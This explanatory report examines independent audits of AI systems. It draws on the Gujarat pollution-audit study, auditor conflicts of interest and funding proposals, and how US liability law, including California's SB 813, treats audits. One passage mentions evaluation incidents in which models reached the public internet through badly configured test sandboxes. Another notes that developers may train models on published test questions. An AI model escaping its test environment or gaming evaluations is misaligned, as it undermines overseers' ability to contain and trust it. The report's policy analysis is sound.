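The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

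The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts and many remained over the limit. The regulator's penalties help explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

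Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They also give reasons to think that the changes depend on each other. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings. Back-checks are less effective if plants can still seek out lenient auditors, and a higher fee alone might only increase a dishonest auditor's profit.

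In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state, using software that leaves neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice. According to J-PAL, the plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. A client can therefore pay for an audit without choosing the auditor or bargaining over the fee.

### What carries over to AI

Random assignment and fixed fees would be easiest to copy for ordinary products. An industry body could keep a list of qualified firms, assign one to the pharmacy chatbot and set the fee by the amount of testing. Frontier AI has far fewer assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, whereas a frontier developer might find only two or three organizations able to test for a particular biological danger. Random assignment among so few would do little to stop a developer from predicting its next assessor or trying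 to please it.

Assessors of frontier AI also need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields, such as financial auditing, assignments may need to last longer than a year. Longer assignments save effort but give the auditor and the client more time to grow close.

Back-checks could work well for narrow tests. A second firm could put 2,000 new dosing questions to the same version of the chatbot that the first firm tested. If the first firm reported six excessive doses and the second found 40, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and someone should investigate. Even a modest rate of checking can deter cheating. If each job has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the results of ten jobs has about an 11% chance of avoiding every check (0.8¹⁰).

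But some AI assessments are harder for a second team to repeat. The Gujarat auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants with the same technology and standard procedures. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research depended on interviews, confidential records and judgment. If another team reached a different answer, readers would not know which team was wrong. An accuracy bonus would also be hard to design, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare with the estimate.

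The effect on behavior may be the hardest part to reproduce. Gujarat's plants had to file audits, and the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Even so, roughly 30% of plants filed no report in a typical year. An AI company that volunteers for an audit can refuse an assigned auditor or withdraw, and it may face no penalty for a bad result. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

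### Why reputation may not be enough

Auditors sell credibility, so an auditor that approves unsafe products could lose its reputation and then its customers. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more, but reputation did not prevent widespread false reporting under the old system.

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says Andersen had earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Andersen had a famous name to protect, and the scandal destroyed the firm, but only after Enron's employees had lost their jobs and pensions.

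Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay, have a similar conflict when the borrower pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex mortgage-era securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

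After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It restricted the other services auditors could sell to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

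Reputation may restrain AI auditors even less, because outsiders often cannot tell a bad audit from a good one. The pharmacy chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose a year after its audit, when its maker has already changed the model three times. The auditor could then blame the new version, and may be right.

### Which remedy fixes which problem

An auditor can fail because the client influences it or for other reasons, and each of the usual remedies prevents only some of these failures.

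| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on result-dependent fees | The auditor earns more for a favorable conclusion | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Pooled funding | The client can stop paying a strict auditor | The client may still choose the auditor or limit its access |
| Assignment by an outsider | Auditor shopping | The client may withhold evidence |
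| Rotation | The auditor grows close to one client | The client may choose a lenient replacement |
| Limits on consulting | The auditor protects a larger contract | The audit fee may be large enough to matter |
| Back-checks | The auditor invents results or works carelessly | A second team may be unable to repeat the work |
| Published methods | The auditor chooses easy tests | Developers may train models on the published questions |
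| Accreditation | The auditor lacks the necessary skills | A skilled auditor can still be lenient |

Koivula and Tlaie propose combining pooled funding with assignment. Frontier developers would pay into a fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a company investing $19 billion to $100 billion. Even $10 million would pay for several AAL-2 audits, which cost $1 million or more each.

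The fund would need protection from its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founders and provide the initial money, but they want an independent nonprofit to run the fund. If developers controlled the nonprofit's board, they could recreate the original conflict of interest by favoring assessors they liked. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to have a safe way to report interference.

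Other possible funders include regulators, insurers and businesses that use AI in risky settings. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues called for progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026, but did not think the evidence was strong enough to recommend any one funding model.

Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation and accreditation may not be enough on their own. Its auditors already had to hold certificates and could not keep the same client for more than three years, yet they regularly filed false reports. When an auditor's term ended, the plant could choose another lenient one. Koivula and Tlaie propose combining rotation with a fund that chooses the auditor, which would prevent companies from picking lenient replacements.

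Financial auditors also have rules against depending too much on one client. Brundage and colleagues report that the usual warning threshold is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A frontier AI assessor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each, which exceeds both thresholds. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that assessors could take on other work to spread the risk.

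Standard contracts would make auditor shopping harder, because a company could not look for an assessor willing to accept worse access or a veto over publication. At present, the public sometimes does not learn who the assessor was. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. The risk of a lawsuit over a careless report would give auditors another reason to be careful.

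### Finding people who can do the work

Independence has little value if the auditor doesn't understand the system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety assessment. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute more than 100 technical staff. Assessors rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model, and sometimes had only days.

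Many people with the right skills have worked for the companies they would assess. Some still own shares in them, which they may be unable to sell while the companies are private. Others may hope for a job there later. Brundage was OpenAI's policy chief before founding AVERI. Former employees may know a company's weak points, but they may also go easy on it or on old colleagues.

Excluding all such people could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues propose different rules for different roles. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company under review, but other team members could own some if they disclosed them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, both ways. If a long wait would exclude someone with a rare skill, that person could do a narrow technical task under an independent lead auditor.

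Even an honest assessor can make dangerous mistakes. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents in third-party cybersecurity evaluations in which a badly configured test environment let its models reach the public internet. The company concluded that both developers and outside evaluators needed more secure environments as models became more capable.

The field has not agreed on what a qualified auditor should know. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience in managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should accredit them. Some feared that certification would not make practices consistent enough to improve them. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, so that an auditor of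 hiring software, for example, would not need the same training as someone who tests models for biological dangers.

Standards for the work itself are also new. Interviewees wanted them for consistency, but some had found that working to a standard could narrow an auditor's task too much. METR, AVERI and other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, bars payment that depends on results, requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, and lets them choose their methods. Governments also offer guidance, such as French advice, summarized by UK AISI, that evaluators short of time, access or expertise should start by working out which decision their results will inform.

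Developers are helping to shape these standards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design tests, based on the company's experience. OpenAI knows a great deal about testing its models, but it would benefit from standards that favor tests it can pass. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to approve standards, inspect audits and remove bad auditors, with the government having the final say on its standards. Some California legislators have a more modest plan, which Deb (2026) describes as a voluntary scheme using accredited independent experts.

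### Can assessors do without the developers?

For now, assessors cannot do much of this work without help from developers. For example, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to become dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. It judged that few outsiders had the equipment and expertise to repeat its experiments, so it asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results. They recommended changes over several weeks, and OpenAI altered its retraining process in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

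This is a good argument for cooperation, and a strict ban on contact with developers would make many frontier assessments worse. But OpenAI could have worked just as closely with reviewers chosen and paid by an independent fund. The need for shared expertise does not justify letting the developer choose its reviewers or approve what they publish.

Access is a harder problem because a developer can refuse it unless the law requires it. A developer could reduce the pressure on assessors by promising several years of access in advance, on terms it could not change after a critical report. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that an assessor can depend on a developer and still criticize it in public. But readers cannot tell how often other assessors have left out a criticism to protect their access.

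## Does an audit protect a company from liability?

A good audit can help a company defend itself, but it rarely ends a lawsuit. A judge or jury will usually treat it as one piece of evidence about how careful the company was. Under current American law, passing an audit does not appear to stop an injured person from suing over an AI product. In 2025, California lawmakers considered giving audits that effect but dropped the proposal. Existing protections mostly cover penalties sought by state officials or lawsuits over stolen data, and they usually depend on a company's own testing or its use of a recognized framework.

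### Evidence of care

Most claims over injuries caused by carelessness fall under the law of *negligence*. The claimant (the person suing) must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI certification, describes the purposes of this kind of liability as compensating injured people and giving businesses a reason to be careful.

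Courts have no exact formula for reasonable care, but the American judge Learned Hand suggested a useful comparison in 1947. In Hand's view, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter that stops the pharmacy chatbot from recommending excessive doses of a common painkiller would cost the chatbot's maker $20,000 a year. Without the filter, there is a 10% chance each year that a customer will suffer an injury costing $400,000. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, which is more than the filter costs, so the company should buy it.

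An audit can supply evidence about P. If the auditor's tests suggested that the chance was closer to 2%, the expected loss would be $8,000, and the company could argue that its decision not to add the filter was reasonable. An audit that never covered painkillers would not support that argument. Even a thorough audit would lose much of its value if customers then began to complain about painkiller doses, because a careful company responds to new information.

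Following industry custom helps a company in the same limited way. In 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. The tugboats towing them had no working radios, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Hand wrote that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt new devices and that "Courts must in the end say what is required."

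Courts generally treat formal standards the same way. A committee writes a standard for many companies, often with the industry's help, and may take years to update it, while a court has to decide what one company should have done on a particular day. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, lets the chatbot's maker choose its own acceptable error rate, so a certificate is evidence that the company manages its risks but not that it chose a reasonable rate. Departing from a standard doesn't prove carelessness either, since the company may have had a better method.

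The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, told the committee that courts can already take audits into account. A company that follows a certifier's good standards can argue that it met its duty of care, and a claimant can object if the standards are poor.

As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided a case in which an AI audit changed the outcome. Predictions about how courts will treat AI audits therefore rest on older cases about other products and on the wording of new laws.

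### Defective products and broken rules

In a *product liability* case, the claimant argues that the product was defective. Many states apply strict liability to at least some defects, so a seller can lose even if it took every reasonable precaution. An audit of the company's procedures may therefore be irrelevant. Tests of the product are more useful, especially in a dispute over design, where a court may weigh the product's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer design was practical.

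States disagree about how much of this evidence a jury may hear. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom in a strict liability case for some purposes but not others. Pennsylvania's highest court was stricter in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a case about a man who fell through a scaffold. The trial judge did not let the jury hear that the scaffold's design met industry standards, and the high court upheld a $2.5 million verdict against the manufacturer and seller. An AI company facing a similar claim in Pennsylvania might be unable to mention its certificate at all.

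Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot counts as a "product". In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot, brought after a teenager's death, go forward to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

A regulator usually asks whether a company broke a specific rule, so an audit helps only if it covered that rule. Officials may also consider an audit when deciding whether to open a case, whether to accept a fix and how large a penalty to seek. A company cannot usually count on that unless a law or official policy provides for it.

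### How California's SB 813 changed

An early version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, dated March 26, 2025, would have given an outside check much more weight in court. The state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If an AI model or application was certified by one of them at the time of an injury, the certification would have been an *affirmative defense*, meaning that a defendant who proved it would defeat the claim even if everything the claimant alleged was true. The defense covered claims for personal injury and property damage, except those involving intentional misconduct.

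The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and suggested that companies build certification into their legal defense and insurance plans. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called it "near total immunity". The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

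Three groups that work on technology policy and children's rights raised a more extreme case, in which an armed drone accidentally brings down an airliner. The drone's developer would have escaped liability unless it had meant to hit the plane. That would have been true even if the attorney general had already begun revoking the certifier's designation, because only the certificate's status on the day of the injury mattered.

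The committee also worried that certifiers would compete for clients who were buying legal protection as well as a good reputation. This would make the auditor shopping described earlier more serious, since a company that found one lenient certifier could avoid paying injured people. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers.

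Business groups also opposed the bill, but in the letters the committee quoted, they did not object to the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to rely on established bodies such as ISO and feared the new certifiers would exclude the industry's knowledge.

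McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a *rebuttable presumption*. A court would assume that a certified product's developer had taken due care until the claimant introduced admissible evidence that the court found contradicted this. The presumption would have protected only the developer, whereas the committee had read the original defense as protecting any company or person using the product. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025), a legislative tracker, records that a committee stopped this version from advancing on May 23, 2025.

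The next version contained neither protection. Lawmakers deleted the presumption and replaced the certifiers with independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state would designate to assess AI risks, according to the official summaries of each draft collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill had no rule on how courts should treat an audit until a hearing on July 1, 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the rule among several amendments made in response to comments from interested groups. None of the consumer groups that fought the immunity in 2025 appears on the committee's list of opponents, which suggests that the immunity was their main objection.

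The Senate approved the final text 37 to 0, and the governor signed it on September 9, 2026. Under section 8898.4(b), reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. A company therefore cannot claim that such an audit settles the case, though a claimant will find it hard to dismiss the audit as irrelevant. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already treat audits in much the same way.

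The provision doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, but it leaves unclear which standards count. California's Government Operations Agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes the criteria for designating IVOs, and a judge may have to decide whether every standard the agency considered was "identified" under the law. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to finish, so companies may wait a year or more to learn which audits qualify.

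The July draft covered only an audit "performed on the system or model", but the final law omits those words. A company might therefore cite an audit of its internal procedures, even if nobody tested the product. The provision also does not require a favorable result, so a claimant could cite a bad audit. A judge can still exclude relevant evidence for other reasons. For example, a written audit report may be hearsay, so the company might have to call the auditor to testify.

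SB 813 does not require any company to get an audit, and failing to follow one of its standards does not by itself create liability. A company with no audit can still defend itself with its own test results and records.

### One injury under four rules

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer to take twice the maximum dose of a painkiller. She follows the advice, damages her liver and loses $400,000 in medical costs and wages. An outside auditor had certified that version of the chatbot under a recognized standard. But the company had ignored two earlier reports in its complaint log of excessive doses of the same painkiller, and it had declined to buy the $20,000 filter.

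If the law gives an audit *no special effect*, the customer must persuade the jury that the company was probably careless and that its carelessness probably caused her injury. The log and the price of the filter are strong evidence of carelessness. The company can ask to present the audit to the jury, and the judge will apply the ordinary rules of evidence. If the auditor tested only the chatbot's privacy, the judge may well exclude the audit.

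If the law makes the audit *admissible evidence*, as SB 813 in effect does for qualifying audits, the jury is more likely to hear about it. The auditor might testify that only six answers in 2,000 were wrong, and the customer's lawyer might ask whether any of the six concerned painkillers. The jury can still decide that a careful company would have acted on the complaints, so the customer's chances of winning change little.

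Under a *rebuttable presumption* like the one in the 2025 draft, the court starts by assuming that the company took due care. If the customer produces the log and the judge finds that it contradicts the presumption, the company loses that advantage and the jury weighs the evidence as usual. The draft's presumption would have protected companies less than its name suggests, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. Lawmakers could write a stronger version, for example by requiring the claimant to bring "clear and convincing" evidence.

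Under the affirmative defense in the original 2025 bill, the company only has to prove that the chatbot held a certificate when the customer was hurt. She then loses unless she can show intentional misconduct, even if everyone agrees from the log that the company was careless. Her lawyer would probably challenge the certificate instead. If the company had updated the chatbot the day before she was hurt, the two sides might argue for months over whether the certificate covered the new version.

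| Rule | If the customer has the complaint log | If she can show only the bad answer and her injury |
|---|---|---|
| No special effect | The jury decides, and may or may not hear about the audit | Her case is weak unless an expert can explain what the company should have done |
| Admissible evidence | The jury decides after hearing about the audit | Her case is slightly weaker, because the audit supports the company |
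| Rebuttable presumption | The log probably overcomes the presumption, and the jury decides | She probably loses |
| Affirmative defense | She loses | She loses |

In a strict liability claim, the presumption of due care would have been little help to the company, since a company can be liable for a defect in its chatbot despite taking care. The affirmative defense would still have defeated the claim, because it covered personal injury claims whatever their legal basis. Neither rule clearly covered a leak of the customer's prescriptions, which might cause no physical injury or property damage.

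### Protections in other states

"Safe harbor" can mean anything from complete immunity to a chance to fix a mistake before paying a penalty. The table below lists the main examples, including bills that never became law.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's cybersecurity law (2018) | In force | A written security program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | A defense to certain claims over data breaches |
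| Texas's AI law (2025) | In force | Discovering a violation in one of several listed ways, including testing | A defense when the state seeks penalties |
| California's SB 813 (2026) | Signed; expected to take effect January 1, 2027 | An audit that follows an identified standard | Evidence that a court may weigh |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (2026) | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Fixing a violation within 60 days of a notice | A chance to avoid a state lawsuit |
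| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Replaced before it took effect | A risk program based on a recognized framework | Would have helped show reasonable care |
| California's SB 813 (2025 drafts) | Dropped | Certification by a designated private body | Would have given an affirmative defense, later a presumption |
| Illinois's SB 3444 (2026) | Stalled | Published safety documents and no reckless or intentional conduct | Would have given immunity for certain catastrophes |

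Ohio's Data Protection Act is a common model for these proposals, although it covers cybersecurity, not AI safety. Suppose thieves steal an Ohio pharmacy's prescription records, and customers sue the pharmacy for failing to protect the records. The pharmacy has an affirmative defense if it had created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. The law lists the frameworks, which include NIST's cybersecurity framework and the ISO 27000 series. How extensive the program must be depends on the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. When a framework is revised, the business normally has a year to conform to the new version.

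The Ohio defense covers *tort* claims, the branch of law that includes negligence, so customers could still sue for breach of contract. The pharmacy doesn't need an outside audit to use the defense, though one would help it prove that it followed its program. Courts appear to have decided few cases, if any, on this defense, so its value is uncertain. The defense may also suit cybersecurity better than AI. Security experts agree on many basic precautions, such as encrypting stored records, but AI experts have no similarly settled list for keeping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

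**Texas.** The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids companies to develop or use AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company normally has 60 days after notice to fix a violation. The penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is $80,000 to $200,000.

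A company has a defense if it discovered the violation through feedback, through testing such as red-teaming, or by following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework. Following the NIST framework therefore doesn't protect a company by itself. The defense doesn't require an outside audit, though a violation found by an outside tester should qualify.

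If a manager at the pharmacy chain set its hiring software to reject women and a tester hired by the chain noticed, the chain could use the testing defense against a suit by the attorney general. The law also presumes that a company used reasonable care, whether or not it was audited, unless the evidence shows otherwise. But the customer with the damaged liver would sue under ordinary injury law, where the testing defense does not apply.

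Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, covering systems that influence important decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies that used such systems had to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk program consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law also offered a defense to a company that followed a recognized framework and found and fixed a violation through testing, feedback or internal review.

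No company used these protections. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, about two months before the law was due to take effect. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments that companies would have needed for the old safe harbor. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that companies using these systems no longer have to run risk management programs. A company can still do this work voluntarily, but doing so no longer earns it protection under the Colorado law.

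The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results. Compliance "is not a defense" to a violation of any other law. If the pharmacy chain sent every notice that Colorado requires but its hiring software discriminated, rejected applicants could still sue under the state's discrimination laws. A court would divide liability between the chain and the software vendor according to their relative fault, and evidence of careful testing might affect the split. The law voids any promise by the vendor to pay for the chain's own discrimination, but the chain could still buy insurance.

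The main protection left is a chance to correct violations. If the attorney general thinks the chain can fix a violation, it normally gets 60 days to do so before a lawsuit, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This protection expires on January 1, 2030. An audit could help the chain find missing notices before an official does, but the law doesn't reduce a penalty just because the chain was audited. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI developer x.AI could delay the new law's start.

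### Illinois's SB 3444

A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would have given frontier developers more protection and required less outside scrutiny. The official summary of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) gives two main conditions for immunity from liability for "critical harms". The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website. The bill would not have required an audit, and a developer could have met the publication requirement in other ways, including by agreeing to follow European Union safety rules.

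*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The immunity would have extended to cases in which AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to *It’s just a bill* (Capitol Fax, 2026).

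The bill would thus have protected developers from claims over the largest disasters but not over smaller accidents. A developer whose carelessness led its model to contribute to 99 deaths could have faced ordinary claims, but it could have been immune if the toll had reached 100. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set "the bar very low" because intentional misconduct involving AI would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic also opposed the bill.

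The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that also opposed the bill, cited its own poll in which 90% of respondents in Illinois rejected exempting AI companies from liability. Its question was about exemption in general, so the result doesn't show what people would think of a narrower exemption in exchange for strict audits.

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, but in May it told the Illinois Senate that it did not support its liability protection. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes the company as explaining that it had backed the bill for its contribution to a national approach to frontier safety and had stayed silent on the protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires third-party audits. On May 22, SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee after missing a deadline. Lawmakers could in theory revive it before their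 term ends in January 2027.

### Should lawmakers trade immunity for audits?

Supporters of SB 813's original version argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate well. They said independent experts could update their standards as the technology changed, and legal protection would give companies a reason to follow those standards. McNerney promised strong standards without subjecting California's developers to "endless red tape".

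A company's lawyers might advise against a voluntary audit that offers no legal benefit, because it costs money and may produce a record of faults that a claimant can later use. A company that followed expert advice may still lose a lawsuit, because jurors who have seen a terrible injury may think the danger was obvious all along. A certificate with a known legal effect would make that risk easier to predict and insure.

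The usual objection to immunity is that it gives the company less reason to take further precautions. In the painkiller filter example, a company liable for injuries saves an expected $40,000 a year by spending $20,000. With the affirmative defense, the filter would save it nothing, apart from any benefit to its reputation, and customers would bear the expected loss. The company would still buy the filter if the certifier required it, so the case for immunity depends heavily on whether certifiers would identify and require every precaution worth its cost, including those against dangers that appear after the audit.

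The California Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that any certifier could foresee all the risks of systems that operate in open-ended settings. It also pointed out that a company that buys certified software would have a reason not to investigate the software's dangers, because ignorance would make intentional misconduct harder to prove.

Immunity would also make auditors' mistakes more harmful. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, the lenient audit passed 140 unsafe ones and the strict audit passed 40. If a pass brought immunity, people injured by those products could not recover their losses. Without immunity, they could still try to prove that the company had been careless.

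Liability is a weak incentive to prevent the largest disasters. A developer worth $10 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can pay at most a fifth of it, so it has less reason to prevent the disaster than society does. This is a good argument for audits before a model's release or for compulsory insurance, but a poor one for immunity, which would remove the incentive that remains.

Companies' behavior so far gives some reason to doubt that immunity is necessary. Anthropic opened its records to METR without it, businesses buy ISO certificates to reassure customers, and two leading developers supported compulsory audits in Illinois. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reward enough. But these examples don't show whether smaller companies would volunteer, or whether frontier developers would accept the deeper, more intrusive audits at AAL-3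 and AAL-4.

Lawmakers who want to reward audits could offer companies limited protection from liability instead of full immunity, as Connecticut did for cybersecurity in 2021. Under its law, a business that follows a recognized security framework does not have to pay punitive damages (extra money meant as punishment) after a data breach, unless it was grossly negligent or acted willfully. Customers can still recover their losses. A similar rule for AI could cover only the version and risks that an auditor had tested, and the protection could end if the company ignored later warnings. The chatbot's maker would then have a reason to get an audit, and the customer with the damaged liver could still seek her $400,000.

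## Can an audit increase legal exposure?

An audit can increase a company's legal exposure, mostly because of what the company does with the result. An injured customer's lawyers may be able to obtain the report, which may show that managers knew about a danger and did not fix it. A company that exaggerates a good result can break the law even if the audit was sound. The auditor can also be sued, and that risk may lead it to charge more or decline the job.

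### A finding that nobody fixed

In a negligence case, it matters whether the company knew or should have known about the danger. Lawyers call this *notice*, and a dated audit report with a list of recipients is strong evidence of it.

In the painkiller filter example, while the chatbot's maker reasonably believed that an injury was unlikely, it could argue that the filter was not worth its price. If an auditor finds that the chatbot doubles the maximum dose for customers who mention arthritis, and puts the yearly chance of an injury at 10% instead of 2%, the filter costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The company can then no longer use cost to defend leaving out the filter.

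| Date | What happens | What the customer's lawyer can argue |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The auditor reports the fault and rates it as serious | The company knew about the danger from this day |
| March 9 | An engineer estimates that the filter will take six weeks, and suggests blocking painkiller questions until then | The company had a quick, cheap precaution available |
| March 12 | A manager postpones both until after a sales conference | The company chose to delay |
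| May 20 | The company releases an update without the filter | Its engineers had time for other work |
| June 8 | A customer follows the chatbot's advice and damages her liver | The company had 98 days to act |

If the customer had been hurt on March 4, the finding would have done the company much less harm, because nobody could have built and tested the filter in two days. By June 8, the filter could have been running for seven weeks.

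The law sets no general deadline for repairs. A reasonable time depends on how serious the danger is and how easily the company can reduce it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would make the largest frontier developers hire licensed IVOs, suggests what its sponsors consider prompt. A developer would have 14 days after receiving an IVO's report to describe in writing how it was responding to the recommendations, though its plan could allow much longer for the repairs themselves. The IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

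Proof that a company knew about a danger can also increase the damages. In 1981, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, on top of about $2.5 million in compensation, in a case over the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and cheap design changes would have reduced it. A company can therefore face evidence that it knew of a danger even if it keeps outside auditors away.

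A company doesn't have to accept every finding. If the auditor misread a label, the company can record why it disagrees and who checked the finding. A jury may reject that explanation, but giving one is easier to defend than ignoring the warning.

### Can the company keep the report secret?

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. An audit of the product that hurt the claimant is relevant, so the company must usually hand it over unless a legal protection applies.

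*Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. It can also cover communications with a technical expert whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. It protects these communications but not the underlying facts, so the injured customer's lawyer could still question the company's engineers under oath about excessive doses, or have an expert test the chatbot.

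*Work-product protection* covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court can override the protection for factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere.

In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, Capital One tried to protect an outside security report as work product. The bank had used the security firm Mandiant since 2015. Under a January 2019 work order, Mandiant would investigate and report on any security incident, and the bank paid for this from a fund labeled "business critical". In July 2019, the bank confirmed a data breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later, the bank and its lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant. Mandiant would now work under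 the lawyers' direction and send its report to them, but the services and payment terms stayed the same.

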